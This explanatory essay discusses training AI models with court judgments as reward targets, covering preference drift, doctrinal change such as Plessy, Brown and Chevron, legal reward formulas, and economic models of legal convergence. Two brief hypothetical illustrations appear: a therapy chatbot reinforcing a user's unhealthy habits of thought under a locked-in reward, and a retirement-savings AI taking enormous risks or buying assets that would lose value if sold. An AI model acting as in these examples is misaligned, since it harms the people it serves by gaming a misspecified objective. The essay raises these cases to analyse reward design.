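# Court decisions as a reward target for AI: how the law moves and how models trained on it go stale

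## What it means to train a model on court decisions

To train an AI model on court decisions, a developer gives it the facts of a dispute, compares its answer with the court's, and adjusts the model so that matching answers become more likely. The court's decision is the reward target, the standard used to score the model's answers. Courts produce many such decisions through adjudication, which means deciding disputes one case at a time with a binding result. The approach appeals to some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with human values, because a judgment gives a public answer to a question on which people disagreed.

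Courts change their rules, so a decision that is correct when a developer trains a model on it might be one that no court would reach a few years later. The model keeps giving the old answer until someone retrains it or supplies the new law another way.

### How a reward steers training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In arithmetic, a short program can compute the reward by checking whether the final answer is right. The helpfulness of an explanation can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on examples that people have labelled and use it to score the outputs.

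Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual sequence. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model's ratings. The preferences usually come in pairs: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The reward model gives each answer a number. If d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap into a probability that a person would make that choice:

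P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average −log P over all the pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Court decisions are easy to use in this kind of training. The chosen answer can be one that agrees with the court, and the rejected answer one that does not. A developer can instead label each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect and use those labels to train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model. Judgments have an advantage over ordinary preference data because a court that decides a legal question has to commit to an answer. In ordinary preference data, Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative and need not be correct.

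### The assumption of a fixed target

The formula above includes a prompt and two answers but no date, so two comparisons made twenty years apart count equally, as if the people who made them had applied the same standard. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) identifies this as a key assumption of current preference-training methods and calls the changes that violate it "preference drift". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes most alignment methods for the same assumption and considers one repair, aiming at what people would want if they were better informed. This accounts for people changing their minds when they learn new facts, but not for changes in their informed preferences themselves.

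The problems that arise in practice depend on when the developer learns the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot whose developer learns a reward model from a user's preferences at the start, then trains the chatbot to score well on it over long conversations. If the user at first endorses unhealthy habits of thought, we should expect the chatbot to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and find faults in all of them.

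A legal system has rules about which of two conflicting decisions governs today, whereas nothing settles whether a person's earlier or later self should prevail. The developer of a law-trained model therefore has less trouble working out which standard counts than keeping up with it as it changes.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a simple formula for keeping up. In their simulations of personal AI assistants, the assistant's picture of its user's values, M, moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's actual values, V, at each step:

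M(next) = (1 − λ) · M(now) + λ · V(now)

If the values change once and then stay fixed, with λ at 0.1, about 35% of the gap remains after ten steps. If a developer trains a model once on a fixed set of judgments and never updates it, λ is 0 from then on and the gap never closes. Developers often penalise a model during training for straying too far from a trusted earlier version, but *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that this penalty only limits how far the model moves and does not repair a stale reward.

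### How judge-made law changes

In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, courts are expected to follow earlier decisions, called precedents. A line of decisions on one question builds up a doctrine, the rule or test that those decisions apply. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) explains the process with an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A town forbids vehicles in its park. The ban plainly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, an ambulance on a call or a military truck mounted as a memorial. Each decision settles one such question, and later judges reason from the questions already settled. The doctrine becomes more detailed while the original rule stays in place.

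American law on racial segregation shows how real legal change comes about. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to one, a Louisiana law that required railways to carry white and Black passengers in separate carriages. The majority held that the law did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This doctrine became known as "separate but equal" and stood for more than half a century.

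Courts first narrowed *Plessy* by distinguishing it, which means keeping a precedent but holding that a new fact calls for a different result. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), Texas had opened a separate law school for Black students. The Supreme Court compared the two schools, including the reputation of the faculty and the standing of the alumni, found them unequal, and ordered the University of Texas to admit the applicant. It expressly declined to reconsider *Plessy*. The separate-but-equal rule formally survived, but it was now hard to see how a state could run a segregated law school that satisfied it.

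Overruling goes further, because the court discards the precedent and replaces it with another rule. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), a unanimous Supreme Court held that separate public schools are inherently unequal. Even in this textbook case, the law changed in stages. The Court confined its ruling to public education and did not affirm a judgment striking down segregation on city buses until 1956. Between those decisions, someone labelling the question "may a state segregate its buses?" would have had good reason to expect a change, but no Supreme Court decision on buses to cite for it.

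*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalizes which courts can overrule a decision: a higher court, or the same court if its own past decisions do not bind it. Whether a case has been overruled is determined by later cases and the ranking of the courts, and is not marked in advance. The same is true of real judgments, which matters for training data because the text of a judgment stays the same after it is overruled. The text of *Plessy*, for example, is unchanged since 1896 and does not show that its rule is no longer law.

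Legislatures can also replace a judge-made rule by statute. *Plessy* held only that the constitution permitted segregation, so Congress could still forbid it within the limits of its powers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did so in hotels, restaurants and theatres, including private businesses that *Brown* had not covered. Such a change may not appear in a collection of judgments until the first case under the new statute.

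Overrulings are a small share of court decisions, but they are a normal part of the system. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) uses 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases, of which 17 date from 1810 to 1881, 65 from 1882 to 1953 and 154 from 1954 to 2025. These figures are weak evidence that courts now overrule more readily, because they depend on which pairs the researchers gathered and are not adjusted for the growing number of decisions.

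### Why anyone would choose law as the target

The law changes, but *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) still favours it over other sources of guidance for AI. Developers cannot write down in advance how an AI system should act in every situation. They could survey people, pay them to label ethical scenarios or rely on their own beliefs, but none of these offers an authoritative way to combine conflicting views. Moral philosophy has no body that can end an argument, whereas courts can settle disputed legal questions with answers that people can check. Nay adds that statutes express what citizens value, and case law shows how to apply those general directives to particular facts.

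*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026), a survey by legal scholars and computer scientists, puts more weight on legitimacy. In a democracy, lawmaking is at least supposed to be public and accountable, and in many settings officials must give reasons for their decisions. Private companies write most of the documents that now guide commercial AI systems, with little public input. The survey also argues that law is worked out in more detail. A company can tell its model to "uphold fairness" and add a handful of scenarios, but courts have had to decide what their principles require in real disputes, where both sides press the awkward facts. The survey does not claim that law is enough, and calls it a lower bound because it leaves out much of what people care about.

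A third reason is that judging and alignment resemble each other. Caputo (2026) observes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a judge extends the pattern of past cases to a new one, much as a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt, and that both need some further principle when the past supports more than one answer. The comparison is helpful but weaker when the law changes. Caputo notes that precedent does not bind absolutely, citing *Dobbs* (2022), in which the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion. A competent judge checks whether a precedent is still good law before relying on it, but a training example has no label showing this unless a developer adds one.

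*Plessy* is the obvious objection to training on court decisions, because it was a reasoned decision of the country's highest court, the kind of authoritative resolution that Nay recommends. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held political power and is not a perfect summary of what citizens want. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must not comply with laws that support racial discrimination, but they admit that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could undermine equal application of the law. They suggest international human rights law as one possible backstop. Much of the remaining case for law depends on its ability to correct itself, as it did in 1954, but a model trained once on the decisions of one period learns that period's errors without the later correction.

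### Drift and staleness

Drift is a change over time in the legally correct answer to the same question. Staleness is the error a model makes because that answer has changed since the developer collected its training data.

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, American courts ordinarily had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. In 2015, the correct label for the question "Must the court accept the agency's reading?" was therefore "yes". In June 2024, the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to use their independent judgment, so the correct label in 2026 is "no". A model that learned "yes" from the 2015 data and still gives that answer is stale, because the answer was correct when the data was labeled and "no" would have been an error then.

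Adding new decisions to the old ones may not fix the problem. Suppose a data set contains thirty comparisons on this question that favour "yes", all from before June 2024, and ten later ones that favour "no". If the reward model cannot tell the two groups apart, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives "yes" a probability of 30/40, or 0.75, of being preferred. The reward model then scores the discarded answer about 1.1 points higher, and any language model trained against it will learn to give that answer.

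The old label can no longer be used to answer questions about today's law, but it still correctly records the law in force, meaning the rule that bound the court on the day it decided. Anyone asking whether a judge in 2015 decided correctly still needs that record. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said it was not calling into question earlier cases that had relied on *Chevron*, so particular agency actions upheld under the old method kept the protection of precedent.

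### Three ways a doctrine can move

The harm an old label does depends on how the doctrine is moving. In convergence, the doctrine moves toward a stable rule, which may or may not be a good one. In cycling, it moves repeatedly among the same few rules. In capture, it moves steadily toward the interests of parties who can choose which cases are decided.

A developer who trains on court decisions should treat convergence, cycling and capture differently. If a doctrine is converging, recent judgments are a good guide to future ones, and an up-to-date model will stay roughly right for some time. If it is cycling, the newest judgments may be the next to be abandoned, and a developer who deletes the old ones may be deleting answers that will become correct again. Capture is harder to handle because it can look just like convergence from the decisions alone. Prompt retraining would then make the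 model follow whatever changes the best-organised litigants are making to the law, and the reasons Nay and Kolt and colleagues give for trusting law would no longer support the result.

In 1930, a developer with three decades of decisions applying "separate but equal" to racial segregation would have had good reason to call the doctrine settled. A campaign by lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, was largely responsible for unsettling it. The lawyers chose their cases carefully and began with graduate and professional schools, where inequality was easiest to prove. Litigants who pick their cases can move a doctrine toward a better rule or a worse one, and a developer cannot tell which from the direction of movement alone.

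## Turning a judgment into a reward

To reduce a long judgment to a single reward number, a developer picks the courts, separates the facts of each case from the court's answer, decides which part of that answer to score, and writes a formula that compares that part with the model's output. Each choice builds into the reward some feature of the law as it stood when the court decided, and some of these features go out of date much sooner than others.

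### Picking the courts and separating out the facts

Trial courts decide the most cases and set out the facts most fully, but a higher court can reverse them. A supreme court's rulings bind the courts below it, but it hears far fewer cases and many of them are unusual. Researchers have used both. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) builds a data set called LEGIT from 24,406 civil and administrative judgments of South Korean district courts. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) uses 15,222 judgments of the Supreme Court of India.

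Any collection of judgments is a skewed sample of disputes, because most disputes never reach judgment. Researchers skew it further when they filter the cases. Lee and colleagues kept only cases in which the law leaves the judge no choice about the final order, and dropped claims such as compensation for pain and suffering. This makes the answers easy to mark, but it excludes discretionary decisions, where a judge's values probably matter most, from the training data.

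Jurisdiction matters as much as rank. Two US federal appeals courts can read the same statute in opposite ways until the Supreme Court settles the question, and each reading is the correct label for its own region. A reward model cannot match each reading to its region unless the data records the court, just as it cannot separate old decisions from new ones without dates.

The developer then has to hide the court's answer from the model. In LEGIT, a language model extracts the facts from the whole judgment, because the section headed "Facts" often omits details that matter later. Lee and colleagues checked 50 training cases by hand and found that 92% were answerable from the extracted facts, 6% were partly answerable and 2% were not. Judges also write up the facts after reaching a decision and may stress those that support it, which can teach a model to guess the outcome from the way the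 facts are told.

### Scoring only the result

ReGal uses one of the simplest possible rewards. The model reads a case and predicts whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. A reward model, trained to recognise correct predictions, gives 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The court accepted 53% of the appeals in the training set, so a model that always answered "accepted" would receive an average reward of about 0.53 without reading the cases, if the reward model made no mistakes.

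The trained system did worse than ordinary supervised models and commercial ones, and Nigam and colleagues partly blame the reward model. They used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on judgments in general.

A more lasting problem is that a result label does not record which legal rule decided the case. "Accepted" might mean that a tax assessment was unlawful or that a conviction was unsafe. If the legislature later rewrites the tax statute, the developer cannot tell from the labels which of several thousand accepted appeals depended on the old version.

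### Adding the rule: a worked example

Most recent work on Chinese criminal law scores the rule as well as the result. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, train a model to reason in four steps: extract the facts, find the relevant articles of the Criminal Law, name the charge and predict the sentence. JPO stands for Juris Policy Optimization, and its reward has three parts:

R = 0.75 · R_legal + 0.0625 · R_structure + 0.1875 · R_consistency

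R_structure checks that all four steps are present and not trivially short. R_consistency measures whether each step fits the one before it. R_legal, which carries most of the weight, compares the answer with the court's:

R_legal = α₁ · format + α₂ · articles + α₃ · charges + α₄ · sentence

The format score checks that the answer follows the required layout. The article score multiplies two fractions, the share of the model's cited articles that are correct and the share of the court's articles that the model found. The charge score works the same way. The sentence score falls smoothly as the prediction moves away from the court's figure:

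sentence score = e^(−3 · |predicted − actual| / actual)

In one case that Kang and colleagues print, a man argued with his neighbours about drainage pipes for a village road and pushed one neighbour, who fell and broke his leg. The court convicted the man of intentional injury under Article 234 and sentenced him to 12 months. The model named the same article and charge but predicted 10 months, so it scored 1 each for the article and the charge, and e^(−3 × 2/12), or 0.61, for the sentence.

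To calculate the total reward, suppose the four α weights are each 0.25 and the format is correct. R_legal is then 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.61), or 0.90. Suppose also that all four steps are complete, so R_structure is 1, and that consistency is 0.80, close to the average for a trained model. The reward is then 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.0625 × 1 + 0.1875 × 0.80, or 0.89. Citing one irrelevant article alongside the right one would halve the article score and lower the reward by about 0.09.

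The sentence formula measures relative error, so missing by a few months lowers the score more when the term is short. In another case, the court gave five months and the model predicted eight, which scored only 0.17.

With this reward, a seven-billion-parameter model's average sentence score rose from 0.42 after ordinary supervised training to 0.55 after reinforcement learning, and its score for naming the right articles rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

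### How a rule label expires

A label that names a rule is useful only while the rule lasts, and legislators can amend a statute without renumbering it. Until late 2015, Article 383 of China's Criminal Law ordinarily required at least ten years in prison for an official who embezzled 100,000 yuan or more. An amendment took effect that November, and an official interpretation in April 2016 placed sums from 30,000 up to 200,000 yuan in the lowest sentencing band, which ordinarily carries at most three years.

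Suppose a data set contains a 2014 case in which an official embezzled 150,000 yuan and was sentenced to ten years. A model that predicts 30 months gives a plausible answer under the current law, but its sentence score against the old label is e^(−3 × 90/120), or 0.11. A model that predicts ten years scores 1. Both get full marks for the article and the charge, because those labels haven't changed.

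JPO's consistency term would make this worse. Kang and colleagues calculate it from statistics of the training judgments, including how typical a sentence is for its charge. After a change in sentencing law, a correct new sentence would lose reward twice, once for differing from the old label and once for being unusual. Removing the term lowered a smaller model's sentence score from 0.54 to 0.48, so developers need to replace the statistics along with the labels instead.

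Kang and colleagues collected new judgments from 2024 to 2026 because the standard Chinese benchmark, CAIL2018, draws on older documents that may not reflect recent cases. They extracted the facts, articles, charges and sentence from each judgment, but not the decision date, and placeholders replace dates in the facts to protect privacy. Anyone who reuses the data after a change in the law will have trouble telling which labels the change affects.

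In case law, even identifying the rule is hard, because many decisions can support the same point. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 South Korean Supreme Court decisions associated with one point about transfers of property that cheat creditors. A judgment usually cites only one or two of them, so a model that cited a different but equally good decision would lose marks. For this reason, Lee and colleagues did not score citations. A developer can avoid the problem by labelling the proposition of law and listing the cases that support it. This also makes it easier to find every affected label when a court overrules the proposition.

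### Scoring the reasons

LEGIT converts each judgment into a tree of issues. The top of the tree contains what the claimant wants and the court's final order. The levels below contain the arguments that the court had to accept or reject to reach that order. In one case, beneficiaries sued an insurer for payment after a man's death. They had to show that the death was an accident, which required a sudden, fortuitous and external event. Whether the event was external depended on whether the man had choked or had collapsed from an existing condition.

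A correct final order earns 5 of the 10 possible points. If the tree has N issues below the top, the model earns 2/N points for each one it raises and a further 3/N for each one it also decides as the court did. For a judgment with four such issues, a model that raises three, decides two of those as the court did and gets the final order wrong earns 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 points, whereas a reward based only on the final order would give it none.

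Lee and colleagues trained the same small model, Gemma-3-4B, under both kinds of reward and tested each version on the full ten-point score.

| Training | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.02 |
| Reward for the final order only | 4.31 |
| Reward for the final order and the issues | 4.77 |

As expected, training on the full score raised the full score. Surprisingly, the model rewarded only for final orders got fewer even of those right than the model rewarded for issues as well. In mathematics and programming, developers have had great success rewarding only the final answer.

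The training method suggests a likely explanation. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same case and reinforces the better ones. If all eight get the final order wrong, a final-order reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from that case. Issue scores can still distinguish a nearly right argument from a poor one. An attempt can also reach the right final order by luck, and a final-order reward then reinforces the bad reasoning behind it.

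The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Lee and colleagues did each training run only once, tested on 300 cases and used language models to mark the answers. Two groups of lawyers agreed closely when they marked the same answers (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the stronger commercial models' marks matched the lawyers' less closely, at 0.62 to 0.74. The model that marked the test was also more lenient than the lawyers. After training, the model trained on issues raised fewer of them than before, probably because a wrong conclusion on a minor issue tends to make the conclusions above it wrong too.

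Some of the reasoning in a judgment may still hold after the rule and the result have changed. Lee and colleagues note that issues near the top of a tree depend on legal rules and those near the bottom on inferences from fact. Suppose the law stopped requiring an insured accident to be external. The beneficiaries might now win, but the finding about how the man died would still hold. A developer with the issue tree could relabel the branches that depend on the old rule and keep the rest of the case. Lee and colleagues did not try this, and it would not always work. The majority in *Plessy* reasoned that enforced separation did not mark Black citizens as inferior, and when *Brown* rejected the rule for public schools, it rejected that reasoning too.

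A larger model wrote the reasoning in JPO's training examples after seeing the court's decision. In early experiments it worked backwards from the verdict, so Kang and colleagues instructed it to argue forwards from the facts. They then had people with legal training change one decisive fact, such as the amount of a drug, in each of 500 test cases. The model trained on forward reasoning changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 60% for one trained on backward reasoning. This is good evidence that the model responds to facts, but the experiment didn't test whether it would respond to a change in the law, because the statutes stayed the same throughout.

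### Rewarding the search for law

Some developers let the model look up the law while it works. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model search access to criminal statutes, earlier cases, official interpretations and sentencing guidelines, and rewards it for searching well. In one example, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" leaves out the key question of whether the owner meant to hand over the phone or only to lend it for a moment. A better search includes that fact and covers the distinction between theft and fraud.

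The outcome reward adds up the scores for the articles (S_l), the charge (S_c) and the prison term (S_t), each with its own weight:

R_outcome = α_l · S_l + α_c · S_c + α_t · S_t

The rubric reward scores the searches. A rubric is a list of marking criteria, and a language model gives each search a score s of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 on each criterion c. The weights w within a rubric add up to 1, and the reward is the average over the m searches:

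R_rubric = (1/m) · Σ_j Σ_c w_jc · s_jc

Suppose a model makes two searches, each marked on two equally weighted criteria. The first scores 1 and 2/3, for an average of 0.83, and the second scores 1/3 and 0, for an average of 0.17. R_rubric is then 0.50. The full reward combines this with the outcome reward and a check on format:

R = λ_o · R_outcome + λ_f · R_format + λ_r · R_rubric

Yang and colleagues get the criteria by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same case and asking a language model how the searches differed. They repeat this as the model improves. Removing the rubric reward lowered the overall score slightly, from 61.5 to 59.9.

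When the law changes, a developer can update a database of statutes without retraining the model, and the model's habit of asking what distinguishes theft from fraud should survive many amendments. The outcome labels still need to match the database. If the database contains the current Article 383 and the label comes from 2014, the model will lose marks for finding and applying the right law. The rubrics could reproduce the same error, since Yang and colleagues define a successful attempt as one that agrees with the court.

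### Choosing who does the marking

A formula can compare two prison terms, but assessing a written argument takes a person or a reward model. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models do this in law. It uses 1,331 pairs of answers to mainly Chinese legal tasks. People confirmed which answer in each pair was better, and the reward models were tested on whether they picked that answer.

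General-purpose language models mostly did better than specialised reward models. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best specialised model. Huang and colleagues then trained their own reward model from the small model Qwen3-8B, using about 39,000 pairs of legal answers, and compared it with the original model when given a reference answer.

| Marking method, using Qwen3-8B | Correct choices |
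|---|---|
| Original model, given instructions only | 75.7% |
| Trained to output a score (the Bradley-Terry method) | 73.0% |
| Trained to write out a judgment | 79.0% |
| Original model, shown a reference answer | 82.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 also improved to 91.8% when given a reference answer. Asking models to write their own marking criteria first did not reliably help, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that such criteria are too general. LEGIT avoids this by taking its criteria from the judgment.

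These results favour keeping the law outside the reward model. A developer can replace an outdated reference answer in minutes, whereas a reward model trained on the old rule has to be retrained on new data. The reference answer still has to be kept current, because a marker relying on an outdated one will tend to mark down a model that has the new law right.

### From predicting judgments to guiding an assistant

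Most of these systems predict judgments and do not shape the values of a general assistant. JPO, LegalEvolver, LEGIT and ReGal train a model to predict what a court decided on given facts. A model could predict sentences in fraud cases perfectly and still help someone commit fraud, and none of the four papers tests whether the training changes how the model responds to other requests.

The same scoring methods work for an AI assistant's legal advice. Advice on whether a landlord may keep a deposit, for example, can earn partial credit for each issue it handles correctly, and a marker can check it against a reference answer. Undated labels are a problem here too, and might be harder to notice because users seldom learn what a court would have said.

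Nay's work on fiduciary duty, the obligation to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest, comes closer to guiding conduct. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI system that manages a client's retirement savings. The system takes enormous risks when told to maximise her expected wealth. If it is told to maximise the chance of a comfortable sum, it acquires assets that are nominally worth a fortune but would lose their value if she sold them. Nay proposes including a legal standard in the system's instructions, because courts have already applied the standard to situations that no one listed in advance.

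Reinforcement learning requires a situation, an action and a measure of how good that action was, and a judgment on fiduciary duty can supply all three. For example, an adviser who would earn a higher commission from one fund (the situation) recommends it without telling the client about the commission (the action), and a court holds that he breached his duty (a negative reward). An AI assistant could face the same choice, so the court's ruling is a more useful label for alignment than a predicted prison term.

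Nay built thousands of labels from US court opinions to test whether models understood the duty of loyalty. In January 2023, OpenAI's newest model was right 78% of the time, its predecessor 73%, and a 2020 model 27%, which was worse than guessing. A model that understands the duty may still not act on it. A broad standard like loyalty probably goes out of date more slowly than a sentencing band, but courts can change what it requires in practice without changing the word.

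Another approach keeps decided cases outside the model and gives them to it as examples. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting questions that people might ask an AI system, identifying with experts which features matter, generating variations of the questions and asking the public to judge them. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) retrieves a group's past decisions on similar cases and shows them to the person or model deciding a new one. In the paper's tests, this brought decisions closer to the group's own in four of five groups.

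Both projects consult cases from communities rather than courts, but the method would work with judgments. A developer can remove or annotate an overruled case and the next answer will reflect the change, whereas with a trained reward, the old case has already altered the model's weights. However, a search for similar facts can easily return a case that is no longer good law unless the collection records the case's later history.

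### The record each label needs

Each label needs at least four pieces of information with it, whichever part of a judgment a developer scores. *Chevron*, the 1984 decision on deference to federal agencies, illustrates them.

| Field | Entry for *Chevron* |
|---|---|
| Decision date | 25 June 1984 |
| Court | US Supreme Court, binding on all US courts on questions of federal law |
| Law in force | Clean Air Act, as amended in 1977 |
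| Later history | Rule of deference overruled on 28 June 2024; holding on the Clean Air Act kept as precedent |

A developer can use the decision date to find labels that predate a legal change or to give older labels less weight, but the date does not always identify the law that the court applied. Under Chinese criminal law, courts generally apply the law from the time of the offence unless the newer law is more lenient. Courts deciding cases in the same week can therefore apply different versions of the same article, so the dataset needs a separate field for the version applied.

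The record of a decision's later history should identify which part has changed. In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court set out a rule of deference to agencies and upheld a regulation that let states treat a whole industrial plant as a single source of pollution. *Loper Bright* overruled the deference rule but left the holding on the regulation in place. A label recording that the regulation was lawful is therefore still correct, although the label on deference is out of date.

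The first three fields stay the same once filled in, but later history can change at any time. Lawyers track it with a citator, an index showing how later courts have treated each decision. A developer can check the labels against a citator before each round of training, but has to track new statutes separately if it covers only court decisions.

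## Why legal rules might settle, and what they would settle on

A developer would have far less checking to do if legal rules eventually stopped changing. Some alignment proposals already count on something similar. Caputo writes that supporters of case-based methods, such as *Case Repositories*, hope for "a kind of negotiated convergence", in which people agree on how to decide particular cases even if they can't agree on the underlying principle.

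Economists have debated since the 1970s whether judge-made law converges, and on what. They usually call a rule efficient if it minimises the total cost of accidents, precautions and lawsuits. This standard ignores who bears the cost, so an efficient rule can still be unfair. But it gives "better" a definite meaning, and any claim that the law improves over time needs one.

### Judges who aim for efficient rules

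The simplest argument for convergence comes from Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge. In 1973 he argued that common-law judges tend to choose efficient rules. *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* (Depoorter and Rubin, 2016) summarises his reasons. Judges have little personal stake in the result, face little pressure from interest groups, and see too few cases to redistribute much wealth, but they can reduce waste. A judge trying to reduce waste would make a dog owner pay for a bite if a leash would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

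If every judge reasoned this way, and each rule occasionally came before a court, the law would converge on efficient rules. Depoorter and Rubin collect much evidence that judges are less disinterested than this. Judges' political views help predict their votes, especially on civil rights and less so in tax and securities law. Judges also make the same mistakes as other people. In one experiment, the amount a party demanded at a settlement conference influenced the damages that judges thought appropriate.

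### Bad rules that keep coming back to court

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest, writing separately, argued that litigants could improve the law even if judges had no interest in efficiency. Both relied on selective litigation, meaning that only some disputes reach judgment, and which ones do depends partly on the rule and the parties. A court can change a rule only in a case that the parties have not settled. If disputes under bad rules reach trial more often than those under good ones, courts get more chances to replace the bad rules.

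Landes and Posner (1978) set out Rubin's argument in detail in *Adjudication as a Private Good*. The argument concerns parties who expect to have the same dispute again. Suppose sparks from a railway regularly burn a farming company's crops, and the railway does not have to pay under the current rule. Over the coming years, this rule will cost the farm 100 and the railway 20. If the railway had to pay, it would fit spark guards, and the costs would be 30 for the farm and 60 for the railway. The total would fall from 120 to 90, so making the railway pay is more efficient.

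Suppose also that a trial costs each side 5 and that the court has an even chance of changing the rule. Leaving aside the damages for the latest fire, the farm expects to gain 0.5 × 70 − 5, or 30, from a trial, and the railway expects to lose 0.5 × 40 + 5, or 25. The railway won't offer more than 25 to settle and the farm won't accept less than 30, so the case goes to court. Once the railway is liable, it could expect to gain 15 from a new trial and the farm could expect to lose 40, so the farm would rather accept lower damages than risk one. The two sides therefore settle, and the efficient rule stays in place.

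Priest's version works for people who will never be in court again. They go to trial because they disagree about who will win:

harm × (plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) > combined cost of a trial

If the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 60%, the defendant puts it at 40%, and a trial would cost them 10,000 in total, they will go to court over any harm above 50,000. An inefficient rule gives the person who could most cheaply prevent an accident too little reason to do so. Accidents are then more frequent and more serious, and more of them cause harm above 50,000.

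### When good rules attract the lawsuits

Landes and Posner doubted both arguments, even though Posner had proposed the efficiency hypothesis. Their main objection was that a single decision rarely replaces a rule and instead adds a little weight to one side of a long line of precedents. They had estimated from citations in federal court opinions that a precedent loses only 4% to 5% of its value a year. In Rubin's model, by contrast, a win for the efficient rule changes the law at once, while a loss does not strengthen the inefficient rule.

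Suppose instead that every decision moves the law slightly in whichever direction the court decides. Let p be the chance that the court decides for the efficient rule, G the joint saving to the parties if it does (and their joint loss if it doesn't), and K the combined cost of a trial. The parties' joint gain from going to trial is then:

(2p − 1) · G − K

With G at 30 and K at 10, the parties gain 8 from a trial if p is 0.8, so they go to court. If p is 0.3, a trial would leave them 22 worse off, so they settle. Parties therefore litigate the efficient rules, which grow stronger. People still adjust their behaviour to the inefficient rules, but nobody asks a court to reconsider them.

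Landes and Posner suspected they had overstated this result by assuming that both sides always agree on p. As a precedent ages, lawyers find it harder to predict whether a court will still follow it, and their disagreement can bring the rule back to trial.

Landes and Posner thought Priest's argument failed for another reason. If judges usually follow precedent, frequent litigation of an inefficient rule mostly produces more decisions confirming it. In their illustration, half of all areas of law start with 25% of the weight of precedent on the efficient side, and the other half start with 75%. After a period of litigation, the shares are 12.5% and 80%. The average has fallen from 50% to about 46%, because the inefficient rules attracted more cases and became entrenched faster than the efficient ones improved. Landes and Posner invented these numbers to show the mechanism, so they aren't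 evidence that real law has deteriorated.

The damage is smaller when the parties can agree on different terms. Two companies that dislike a rule of contract law can write a clause that avoids it, and will do so whenever the rule costs them more than writing the clause. A pedestrian and the driver who hits him have no chance to agree on terms before the accident.

*Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law* (Hartline, Linna and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result by treating the legal system as a learning algorithm. If going to court costs the parties more than it is worth to them, courts get too few cases to learn from, and errors persist in settlements. The errors disappear over time if someone can compel or pay people to bring their cases.

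### The mix of rules that courts settle into

Rubin and Priest gave reasons for the law to move in one direction, but did not work out where it would stop. Cooter and Kornhauser took up that question in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges* (1980), which Depoorter and Rubin cite among the models in which efficient and inefficient rules can coexist indefinitely. Even if courts replace bad rules more often than good ones, they sometimes replace a good one, and the number of good rules stops growing when as many are lost as gained.

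Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, calculates where that balance lies. In his model, each jurisdiction has either strict liability, under which a person who causes an accident pays for the harm however careful he was, or a rule under which he never pays. A jurisdiction can change its rule only when a case reaches trial before a judge who opposes the rule, and even that judge sometimes follows precedent.

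Call strict liability S, and let s be the share of jurisdictions that have it. N_S and N_other are the average numbers of trials under each rule per encounter between a possible injurer and a possible victim. Let d be the share of judges who oppose S and b the chance that a judge follows a precedent he opposes. In each period, the share of jurisdictions that give up S is:

s · N_S · d · (1 − b)

The share that adopt it is:

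(1 − s) · N_other · (1 − d) · (1 − b)

The mix is stable when the two are equal. The factor (1 − b) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

s = (1 − d) · N_other / [(1 − d) · N_other + d · N_S]

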